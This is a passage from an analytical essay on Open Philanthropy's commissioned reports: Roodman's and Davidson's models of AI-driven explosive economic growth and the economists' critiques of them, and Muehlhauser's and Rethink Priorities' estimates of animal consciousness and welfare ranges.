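Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Calling the initial growth rate g, the solution is:

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 − gBt)^(−1/B)

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(gB), when output becomes infinite. If initial growth is 3% a year and B is 0.5, this takes 1 ÷ (0.03 × 0.5), or about 67 years.

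| Years from the start | Size of the economy | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 58 | 64 | 24% |
| 62.5 | 256 | 48% |

Each time the economy quadruples, its growth rate doubles, so the next quadrupling takes half as long. The quadruplings take 33 years, then 17, then 8, and so on, so infinitely many of them take 67 years in total.

The economic reason for expecting B to be above zero is that people can share ideas without using them up. Roodman (2020) gives an example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles its workers, factories and skills, which doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would. If it also doubles its technology, every worker and factory becomes twice as productive, and output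 quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple every input, which multiplies output by nine.

The economist Robert Solow's standard textbook model produces steady growth instead of this acceleration because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, for reasons outside the model. Roodman showed that if investment can increase every input, steady growth almost never happens.

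His best estimate of B was 0.55. With that value, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

### Why nobody takes the infinity literally

A similar projection has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

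Infinite output is physically impossible, so Roodman treats the prediction as a sign that the equation stops working before that point. In the equation, for example, every invention spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and such delays keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The basic model also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

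He also tested the model by fitting it to historical data up to a given year and predicting the next figure. When fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 5% chance of the economy being as large in 1820 as it actually was. It also underestimated growth to 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The simple formula shows how much this last error affects the date. With B at 0.55, the economy would already have to be growing by 6.5% a year for output to become infinite 28 years after 2019. Actual growth had averaged about 3.5%, which gives 52 years, or 2071. Davidson noticed the discrepancy and built a version that starts from the actual growth rate. It predicts explosive growth about 40 years later than Roodman's model does, and Davidson trusted it more.

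Roodman expects another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI. But he also thinks a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as take off. He took the result as a reason to consider a wider range of futures, and did not treat 2047 as a forecast.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year, will happen by 2100. That is roughly the pace of growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

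He starts with two trends that point in different directions. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue at about that rate. But the annual growth rate of total world output rose from 0.03% in 5000 BCE to 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only decades away.

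Davidson uses population to reconcile the two. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further. Around 1880, families in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, which broke the feedback loop.

| Period | What extra output produces | World growth |
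|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people | Roughly steady |
| If AI can replace human workers | More AI systems | Accelerates again |

In the last row, a company that wants more researchers can build more computers instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up. If AI can do both research and ordinary work, extra output again leads to more ideas.

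Roodman's model predicts infinite output, but it assumes that extra output always increases the workforce, which has not been true since about 1880. Davidson therefore concludes that the model is wrong for today's economy but might become right if AI could replace people.

Some of his evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from each other for about 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 times. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in many other ways besides population.

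Many economists instead think growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, because the structure of the economy changed. Davidson gives this view some weight, partly because Roodman's model failed to predict the jump. But he argues that someone who believes in one unexplained jump can't easily rule out another.

Davidson also considers the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, so that steady progress requires ever more researchers. The models he uses already include this effect, and with plausible settings, a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers more than makes up for it. Without such AI, the same models predict that economic growth will slow as population growth does, which he thought quite likely.

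### His probability of explosive growth

Davidson concludes that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it then causes explosive growth (more than one in three). These figures are minimums. In an appendix, he puts his actual estimate of the probability of explosive growth at about 30%.

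Davidson's estimate of a more than 30% chance that AI arrives in time draws on Cotra's forecast, a survey of AI practitioners and his own earlier report, which put the chance at only about 15% by 2080. His overall probability therefore isn't an independent check on Cotra's. His finding that economics gives no strong reason to dismiss her forecast in advance is independent of it.

The one-in-three figure has a weaker basis. It depends on whether regulation, shortages of materials, slow experiments or something else would hold the economy back even after AI could do people's jobs. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but he said he had spent "very little time thinking about this issue". Cotra had given a similar warning about her figure for algorithmic progress.

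The economists in the best survey Davidson could find were far more doubtful. Every one of them was 90% sure that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson points out that the survey included only twentieth-century data, with no mention of AI and no questions about extreme outcomes. The economists also rated their own expertise in such forecasts at six out of ten. These are fair reasons to discount the survey, but Davidson still needed economists to read his argument to find out how they would respond to it.

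### What the economists objected to

Open Philanthropy published eight reviews of Davidson's report. Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version, and Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts. Most of the reviewers are economists. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Charles Jones, whose theory of growth Davidson found the most convincing, commented on both Davidson's work and Roodman's.

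In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek asked what was supposed to grow. Official output figures count what people consume and what they invest in order to consume later. He imagined two islands that trade with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AI systems. The humans sell oil and buy AI services, which are wonderful but make up a small part of their spending. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year, while human output grows modestly and might even fall if AI systems bid up the price of energy. Korinek considered something like this to be one of the central scenarios.

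If he is right, AI might transform the world without a tenfold rise in measured growth, and Cotra's definition of transformative AI could then exclude the event she was trying to date. The answer to Davidson's question would clearly be no, but a funder would learn little from it about how much AI mattered.

Korinek also distrusted the extrapolation. The largest animals grew from single cells to dinosaurs at what looked like an accelerating rate, and extending that curve would predict creatures tall enough to reach the Moon. He suspected that several unrelated processes had produced the historical acceleration in economic growth, and wanted to give significant weight to the possibility that none of the known patterns would continue.

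The quality of the ancient data adds to this doubt. Davidson concedes that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. His own tests suggested that it had accelerated before the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel concluded otherwise in a longer study. One reviewer pointed out that some acceleration must have happened, however poor the data, because if incomes had always grown as fast as they have since 1870, people a few centuries earlier would have been too poor to survive. This argument shows that growth sped up, but not whether it did so gradually or in a single jump.

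The same reviewer, an economist who read the final version, thought 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a number. He objected to describing the past rise in growth as tenfold, since it would be a hundredfold if ancient growth was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, and infinite if it was zero. He thought history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%.

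Another economist put the chance of explosive growth in output at roughly zero, even if AI could do every human task, but put the chance of explosive growth in productivity (output per unit of input) at about 20%. He reasoned that people whose wages doubled every few years might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, so output would rise much less than productivity. He also thought Davidson should treat the steady growth of modern times as the default and put the burden of proof on explosive growth. As an analogy, he said his daughter tripled in weight in her first year, but nobody would have extrapolated that rate to her eighteenth birthday.

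A third economist spent about seven hours on the material and found Davidson's assessment reasonable, though he doubted that explosive growth would last.

### The argument about bottlenecks

The most common objection was that a few slow activities could hold back the whole economy. Farmers became so productive that food became cheap, and people spent the money they saved on things that improve more slowly, such as health care. As a result, agriculture shrank from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

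Suppose AI raises productivity by 50% a year in some industries and 10% in the rest. If people spend 80% of their money on products from the fast industries, average growth is 42%. As those products get cheaper, their share of spending might fall to 20%, which would lower average growth to 18%. If their share keeps shrinking, average growth falls towards 10%, the rate in the other industries.

Davidson and one of the reviewers estimated how much output would rise if AI made half of all economic tasks infinitely productive. The reviewer said 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple.

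The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Call it σ. When σ is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do limit total output, and the most that output can rise is:

(1 ÷ share of tasks not automated)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Davidson used a σ of two-thirds, which he understood to be a standard value. This makes the exponent 2, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2², or 4. In the same formula, the reviewer's answer corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. The gap between the results from these two values grows at higher levels of automation.

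| Tasks automated | Maximum output, σ = 0.37 | Maximum output, σ = two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3.8 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 15 times | 10,000 times |

These figures assume that no displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. If they did, both columns would rise by the same factor. At 99% automation, the two columns differ almost 700-fold on AI's economic effect, even though both assume the same AI capabilities. At 100%, no bottleneck remains and the formula has no limit, so the effect depends heavily on the last few tasks.

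Davidson tried to show that output could rise a great deal before bottlenecks mattered. Some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100 without requiring any new inventions, and would take 18 years at 30% growth.

The reviewer replied that this was a different argument from the one in the report. Poor countries already have access to technology they don't use, and economists usually blame corruption, insecure property rights and conflict. Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. He answered that AI could at least supply the skilled labour poor countries lack, which addresses one cause of poverty but not those the reviewer named. Davidson's lack of specialist training did show here, because he had moved from growth theory into development economics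 without dealing with its central question.

Davidson had more success answering an objection about demand. The economist who expected people to work less had argued that nobody wants a dozen refrigerators or an unlimited number of robot servants. Davidson suggested that people might still want robots and AI systems to do medical research. The economist agreed that demand for better health might have no such limit, and that people could keep building machines for that purpose. He also accepted that demand would be a weaker constraint while billions of people were still poor.

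### What changed in the report

Korinek prompted the most important revision. Davidson had asked in his draft whether output increases the supply of labour. Korinek said he should ask whether doubling every input that investment can increase would more than double output. If so, growth accelerates, whether one counts AI as labour or as capital. Davidson rewrote the argument in those terms.

He also explained more clearly how models that assume technological progress differ from those that try to explain it, and added a warning that all the models might omit something essential. He edited the abstract after another reviewer complained that the report seemed to treat explosive growth as the default. He lists no changes to probabilities in his notes on Korinek's review.

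Davidson offered a correction of his own to one economist, who had calculated that 25 years of growth at 30% would require ten times all the technological progress in human history. Davidson pointed out that early progress mostly supported more people rather than making each person richer, and the economist agreed that he might have overstated the comparison.

### Later work by economists and AI researchers

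Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, set out to build on Davidson's analysis in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which assesses the main arguments on each side in more technical detail. In Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. This gives Davidson some support, though not from a separate group of sceptics, since Open Philanthropy funded the paper and Davidson commented on it.

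The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* called both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. It also cited the historian Ian Morris, who has argued that even ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that this would require a transformation because the world doesn't have enough of the resources we use now. Vollrath returned to the subject in July 2023 with a post on his *Economic Growth Blog* called "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?" He answered no in the subtitle.

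The sceptics' simplest argument is still the 2% trend. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, one participant observes that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet hardly show up on a chart of American growth. Davidson answers that those technologies automated some tasks and left people to do the others. This is a good reason to think complete automation would be different, but it also makes the record of steady growth strong evidence that AI short of complete automation would not speed up growth much.

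Some newer models suggest that growth could speed up well before then. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that, in simulations with Epoch's GATE model, growth passes 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated roughly 50–70%. But these results use the model's default settings, and they too depend on how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest.

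Trammell and Korinek, who had both reviewed Davidson's drafts, later surveyed the economic models. According to *Eureka all day long*, they found that even fully automating production would not make growth keep accelerating unless AI also improved technology. If machines did all the work but technology did not improve, growth would settle at a constant rate that depended on how much output was reinvested in machines. For example, if each $100 of machinery produced $40 a year and owners reinvested half of that, the stock of machinery would grow by 20% a year before wear and tear, and so would output.

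This fits what the reviewers told Davidson. The economist who put the probability of explosive growth in output at roughly zero also thought AI doing research was the best argument for it. AI can multiply much faster than human researchers, so it could speed up productivity growth even if ideas became harder to find. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that Davidson expects human-level AI to lead to billions of virtual researchers working on improving AI. Sceptics doubt that more researchers would help as much in fields where each experiment takes years.

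### Mistakes or different assumptions

The economists found weaknesses in Davidson's argument, but no error that would overturn his conclusion. His central claim was that standard models of growth predict acceleration if AI can replace people in both production and research. The economists mostly accepted this as a statement about the models. They disagreed about whether AI would ever replace people so completely, whether the models would still apply if it did, and whether people would choose to turn higher productivity into more output.

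The specialists' expertise helped most with the structure of the argument. Korinek, for example, saw that Davidson had framed a general condition too narrowly. Their expertise helped less with the probabilities. Economists have measured how easily machines replaced workers in the past, but no data show how easily AI that can do nearly everything would make up for the few things it can't. The specialists therefore also relied on judgement when they estimated the probability of explosive growth, and the one who had thought hardest about bottlenecks preferred not to give an estimate.

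Data on the economy may eventually narrow the disagreement. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the American economy was moving towards explosive growth, using measures such as wages, productivity and the share of income going to owners of capital. Five suggested that it wasn't, and the other two suggested a change so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it later in the century. But the data ended in 2014, before any of the AI systems that prompted the question existed.

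## One author or a mixed team: two attempts to compare the minds of animals

Davidson wrote his report alone, and economists then read his draft. A research organisation can instead put specialists on the team from the start. Work on animal minds allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Open Philanthropy gave the subject to one non-specialist, and Rethink Priorities later gave a closely related question to a team of philosophers, psychologists and animal scientists. Both organisations wanted to know what animals feel, which nobody can measure directly.

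### Muehlhauser's report on consciousness

Open Philanthropy chooses causes partly by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, so it has to decide which animals count. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) imagines a fixed sum that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people. To choose between them, a funder needs to know whether trout and pigs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and how much weight their interests deserve. Muehlhauser addresses only the first question, and he considers only one possible reason for a being to count, phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be that being.

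Muehlhauser was not a specialist in consciousness or in the fields he drew on, including neuroscience, animal behaviour and philosophy of mind. The report is about 140,000 words long, and he warned readers that its length reflected how many fields he had covered, not how deeply he knew them. When he studied treatments for insomnia, he could go straight to the randomised trials, but experts on consciousness disagree about which kinds of evidence are relevant. He therefore sampled many kinds and stopped each inquiry long before it was complete. In *Hi, I’m Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness*, Muehlhauser (2017) said he had spent more than 800 hours on the work, including background reading.

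Behaviour is hard to interpret because people do so much unconsciously. As a teenager, Muehlhauser sometimes twisted an ankle while chasing a basketball and felt no pain until the play ended about five seconds later. He suspects that a video would have shown him favouring the ankle before he felt any pain. A fish that protects an injury might likewise feel no pain.

He found no existing theory of consciousness satisfactory, so he tried to estimate probabilities without choosing one. He first guessed how likely various animals were to be conscious, then tried to work out what had influenced his guesses. He identified four factors: how recently the animal shared an ancestor with humans, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has. He never combined them in a formula. Several of the neuron counts below are also guesses.

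| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons | Probability that it is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 7 million years ago | 28 billion | 85% |
| Cow | 97 million years ago | 10 billion | 75% |
| Chicken | 312 million years ago | 221 million | 70% |
| Rainbow trout | 453 million years ago | 12 million | 60% |
| Fruit fly | 797 million years ago | 120,000 | 10% |
| Gazami crab | 797 million years ago | 100,000 | 7% |

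Muehlhauser found it hard to justify going above 95% for any other species, even chimpanzees, or below 5% for any animal with many more neurons than a nematode worm. He guessed that most experts on animal consciousness would find his figures for mammals, birds and fish too low. He thought this was partly because people who doubt that animals are conscious are unlikely to make a career of studying the question, and partly because he trusts published studies less than most scientists do.

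### The experts he consulted and the conclusions he avoided

Muehlhauser asked the philosopher Michael Tye how to investigate which conscious states animals have, and spoke to Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham about what might go into a rough prediction that combined several models. He also interviewed others, including Brian Tomasik, who defends a form of panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic feature of reality), and the AI researcher Gary Drescher, who discussed algorithms that might be components of consciousness.

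Only one established expert on consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers, gave Muehlhauser extensive comments on a draft. A few others he had hoped to hear from weren't interested, which didn't surprise him, because the report was so unlike their own work. Chalmers rejects Muehlhauser's assumption that physical processes fully explain consciousness, but Muehlhauser chose him partly because he is good at criticising a view on its own terms. Muehlhauser spent dozens of hours revising the draft in response to Chalmers's comments.

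Muehlhauser published probabilities in his report because people already act as if they had them, for example by treating fish differently from rocks, and because a number is easier to dispute than a vague impression. He did not claim that the report justified his probabilities, and he was unsure whether anyone should act on such numbers.

Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good reason to think consciousness was much less likely below some line in the animal kingdom, perhaps the line between animals with and without a cortex. He found none, so regardless of the exact figures, he had little reason to treat fish very differently from chickens. Because people kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap, Open Philanthropy began investigating grants for fish welfare. By June 2017 its staff had recommended more than $1 million in such grants.

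During the online discussion, one reader asked why the foundation should rely on a single researcher's values. Muehlhauser doesn't believe in objective moral facts, and he had asked which beings he would care about if he knew more and had longer to reflect. The reader objected that this was only one of many ethical theories, and suspected that the foundation's staff had picked it up from each other. Muehlhauser replied that the staff who made the animal grants disagreed with some of his moral intuitions and did not rely on them alone. But he confirmed that the colleagues most involved in the foundation's philosophy gave this theory unusually high weight.

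### A team of eleven

Muehlhauser suggested that neuroscientists, experts on animal behaviour and others compile a reference book showing which animals have which possible signs of consciousness. Rethink Priorities built something similar for its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023. The project also addressed the question Muehlhauser had left open. It followed five reports on comparing species that the organisation published in 2020, according to its *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*.

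The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists a team of three philosophers, two comparative psychologists, two fish welfare researchers, two entomologists, an animal welfare scientist and a vet. The resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, has an editor instead of eleven joint authors because some people deserved credit for particular contributions (Fischer, 2024).

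The team wanted to estimate each animal's welfare range as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time. The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. On this view, an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 can have experiences about half as intense as a person's. Its total capacity for welfare also depends on how long it lives. If it lives for 10 years and a person lives for 80, its total capacity is one-sixteenth of the person's.

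Nobody has a direct measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, so the team looked for indirect signs, or proxies. It started from three theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings might tell an animal what is good or bad for it, help it compare unlike options, or help it learn. The team then listed more than 90 traits that might be related to these functions. The traits included physiological features and behaviours such as parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, in which an animal gives up a habit that no longer brings a reward.

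The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each of 11 farmed species and graded it from "likely no" to "likely yes". They recorded "unknown" if they found nothing relevant. They aimed to spend an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 combinations but often needed two or three. The searches alone may have taken longer than Muehlhauser's entire project.

They also checked each other's work. At first, honey bees scored "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C), while pigs scored "lean no". The researchers had held the two species to different standards, so they applied the lower one to both and changed the pigs' score. People who had not done the original search for a species then rechecked 15% of its traits. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but never reversed a positive or negative answer.

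### How the team turned traits into numbers

Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the calculation, which the team ran 10,000 times for each animal and model:

1. Draw a probability from the range for each grade, such as 75–100% for "likely yes", and use it to decide at random whether the animal has the trait. Count every unknown as absent.
2. Add up the traits, giving five times as much weight to those the team was confident mattered.
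3. Turn the total into a score with a formula, and divide it by the score of a human, who counts as having every trait.
4. Adjust for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do, then multiply by the probability that the animal is sentient, or able to feel anything.

The models used different formulas in the third step. One used the total, another cubed it, and a third divided the traits related to feeling by those related to thinking, so a less intellectual animal could score higher than a human. If the two groups had equal weight, an animal with 60% of the feeling traits and 40% of the thinking traits would have half the human total. The first formula would give it 0.5, the second 0.125, and the third 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). The same evidence can produce scores that differ by up to a factor of 12.

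The team gave eight such models equal weight. It added a ninth, based only on the number of neurons, although it had argued at length that neuron counts are a poor guide. It called the weight it gave neuron counts a compromise with its community's views. That choice alone lowers the bottom of the range for pigs from 0.20 to 0.005.

Rethink Priorities published these results in January 2023. They already allow for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

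| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

### Comparing a hen charity with bed nets

Health economists measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Averting one DALY gives someone the equivalent of an extra year of healthy life. Suppose again that bed nets save a life for $5,000, and that each person saved gains 50 healthy years. Nets then avert one DALY for every $100.

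Suppose also that a campaign can move hens out of cages at a cost of $1 per hen per year. To illustrate its method, Rethink Priorities assumes that a caged hen is halfway between a neutral state and the worst state possible for a chicken, and that a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there. The move therefore recovers 25% of the negative half of her range. If people and chickens can both suffer as much as they can enjoy life, the benefit of $100 is:

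100 hens × 0.25 × the chicken's welfare range

| Chicken's welfare range | DALYs averted by $100 spent on hens | Compared with bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (5th percentile) | 0.05 | One-twentieth as good |
| 0.332 (median) | 8.3 | 8 times as good |
| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 21.7 | 22 times as good |

The two charities are equally good at a welfare range of 0.04. The costs here are invented, but the example shows how a funder could agree with every fact about hens and mosquitoes and still choose either charity. The answer also depends on how bad a cage is for a hen, which a welfare range doesn't measure. If nine-tenths of a chicken's range lay below neutral, the benefit to hens would be 1.8 times as large.

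In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, Muehlhauser (2018) warned of a further problem: averaging over different possibilities gives different answers depending on the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's experiences matter as much as a person's and a 50% chance that they matter one-hundredth as much. Measured in human units, a chicken's average weight is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. Measured in chicken units, a person's average weight is (1 + 100) ÷ 2, or 50.5, which makes a chicken worth about 0.02 of a person, roughly 25 times less than the first estimate.

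*Welfare and moral weights*, a series of posts on the EA Forum, proposes using human units because people's idea of welfare comes from their own experience. Rethink Priorities also uses human units. Taking averages in these units gives animals more weight.

### Objections and replies

Supporters soon used the project in debates about funding. An EA Forum essay in November 2023 argued that Open Philanthropy should give most of its money for near-term causes to animals, and linked to the team's table of traits. When Fischer announced the book in 2024, in *New Open Access Book*, his team was still working out how to fit the estimates into the methods that funders and policymakers already used.

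British researchers working on policy appraisal avoided comparing animals' minds. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) found no single accepted way to value improvements in animals' lives. Its method scores farm animals' welfare from 0 to 100 and asks food shoppers how much they would pay for a higher score. This gives officials a figure in pounds, but it counts a hen's suffering only as much as shoppers care about it.

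Readers of the 2023 results objected that some proxies might have little to do with how intensely an animal feels. The team shared this doubt about some of them, but it kept a long list because it had no independent measure of feeling to show which ones were bad. Readers also objected that the team recorded traits as present or absent when many come in degrees. Human parents and hens both care for their young, for example, but not in the same way. Fischer's team agreed, but said that any scale for parental care would probably be biased towards humans.

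Another objection was that the team's estimates were probably too high, because its literature review had found few negative results even though many animals probably lack many of the traits. The team accepted that this might justify reducing its estimates by 25–50%, but not by 90%. In the example above, a 50% reduction would leave the hen charity four times as good as bed nets, while a 90% reduction would make bed nets slightly better.

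One commenter rejected hedonism because people also value life itself, freedom, love and achievement, which most animals may be unable to enjoy. The team thought that giving up hedonism might reduce its estimates by only about two-thirds, since pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too. Fischer added that even if such goods made the human range 100 times larger relative to animals', campaigns for farm animals would still look very good in many calculations. That is true only if the campaigns are extremely cheap. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would make bed nets 12 times as good as the hen charity.

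Others worried that the numbers looked too precise. One reader asked Fischer whether the main lesson was that a person is worth about 50 chickens. Fischer answered that this followed only if people mattered purely for the pleasure and pain they experience, and if several other debatable assumptions held. Another reader said the team should have expected this misunderstanding and put the warnings on the graph itself. The team added a clarification to its Twitter thread.

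The team called its estimates placeholders and gave them wide intervals, but Duffy notes that these intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains if the method is right. In 2018, Muehlhauser suggested that someone with certain intuitions might put a conscious chicken's moral weight anywhere from 0.00005 to 10, with 80% confidence. The top of that range is 200,000 times the bottom, while the top of the team's range for chickens is about 430 times the bottom. The two ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but much of the narrowing probably comes from the team's assumptions rather than new knowledge about chickens.

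Fischer still stands by a looser conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, the team estimated a 65% probability that the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of the human range.

### Where the uncertainty went

The specialists reduced the uncertainty about which animals have which traits, and the rechecks suggest that their grades were fairly reliable. But most of the choices that changed the results were made after the grading. For example, Duffy reports a median welfare range of 0.029 for shrimp and a mean of 0.190, so a funder who uses the mean instead of the median would give shrimp more than six times as much weight on the same evidence.

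The problem is clearest with fish. Many readers found it hard to believe that bees had a larger welfare range than salmon. The team agreed that this was implausible, but pointed out that the ranges overlapped, that bees are impressive, and that people may be biased towards vertebrates. The team also knew of no principled way to adjust the scores, so it left them unchanged.

A commenter found a likelier explanation in the probabilities of sentience. The team had started with estimates that three people made in 2019 for various animals, mostly invertebrates. Those estimates didn't include salmon or carp, so the team used the values for crabs. It then updated them with evidence about behaviour, but its formula took a fourth root, which limited the effect of that evidence. Duffy calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and says that a square root would be equally justified. The update raised the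 median probability for salmon from 31% to 33%.

| Animal | Muehlhauser: probability of consciousness | Duffy: median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 70% | 90% |
| Trout (Muehlhauser) or salmon (Duffy) | 60% | 33% |
| Fruit fly | 10% | 33% |
| Crab | 7% | 31% |

If the team had given salmon the same probability as chickens, their median welfare range would have been nearly three times as high, or about twice that of bees. The team included two fish welfare researchers, but a value taken from crabs affected this result more than anything they found about fish. Counting unknown traits as absent lowered the salmon estimate further, and the team suspected that carp and salmon scored below pigs and chickens largely because scientists had studied the fish less.

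It is even harder to combine evidence about consciousness in machines than in animals. Muehlhauser gave AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a less than 5% chance of being conscious. But most of his reasoning about animals didn't apply to it, because it shares no ancestors with humans and has no brain to compare with ours. Rethink Priorities' 2025 model of AI consciousness also combines rival theories instead of choosing one, so its results depend on how much weight each theory gets.

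The mixed team therefore moved much of the uncertainty into how it combined its specialists' findings, though it also made that uncertainty easier to inspect. The commenter could trace the salmon result to crabs because the team had published its starting values, whereas nobody can trace Muehlhauser's 60% for trout in the same way. But he judged each animal as a whole, so he was unlikely to give a trout a crab's probability without noticing.

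## What the reports changed at the foundation that paid for them

Muehlhauser's report on consciousness visibly affected Open Philanthropy's grants for fish welfare. The influence of the AI reports is harder to trace, because AI risk was already a priority for the foundation when they were written. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused the foundation of letting Cotra's and Carlsmith's estimates control its funding. Karnofsky and several people who knew the foundation well answered him in public, and much of the evidence about the reports' influence comes from that argument.

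### A priority older than the reports

In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that his views on several subjects, including the importance of AI risk, had "changed fairly dramatically" over the past several years. Elsewhere that year he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, and explained that without that belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area for the foundation, but a lower priority. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board, well before Cotra started her forecast in 2019.

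The reports tested a belief that the foundation was already acting on. Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Davidson's estimate from very general assumptions was 8%, according to Beckstead, whom the foundation had picked to lead its worldview investigations. Both figures are close to the one Karnofsky had been using, so they gave the foundation little reason to change course. If Cotra had found only a 1% chance, the foundation would have had a reason to cut back.

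Grants are also an imperfect guide to what the staff believed, because Open Philanthropy recommended them but its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, paid for them through Good Ventures. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum says that trust between the two organisations later weakened, and that saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" something became misleading.

### Taking the argument to a wider audience

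Few people will read a 200-page forecast, but many more heard the argument through Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays, which drew on the reports. In *Transcript*, the published text of an interview for his New York Times podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein (2021) warned listeners that the episode would get strange. Klein had trouble believing some of Karnofsky's predictions but thought it was good for people to widen the range of ideas they were willing to consider. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* covered the same argument and included a question about whether Karnofsky regretted the OpenAI grant.

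The essays also gave critics a shorter text to examine. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, written for a competition in constructive criticism, looked at his claims about timelines and how he communicated them.

### Paying people to disagree

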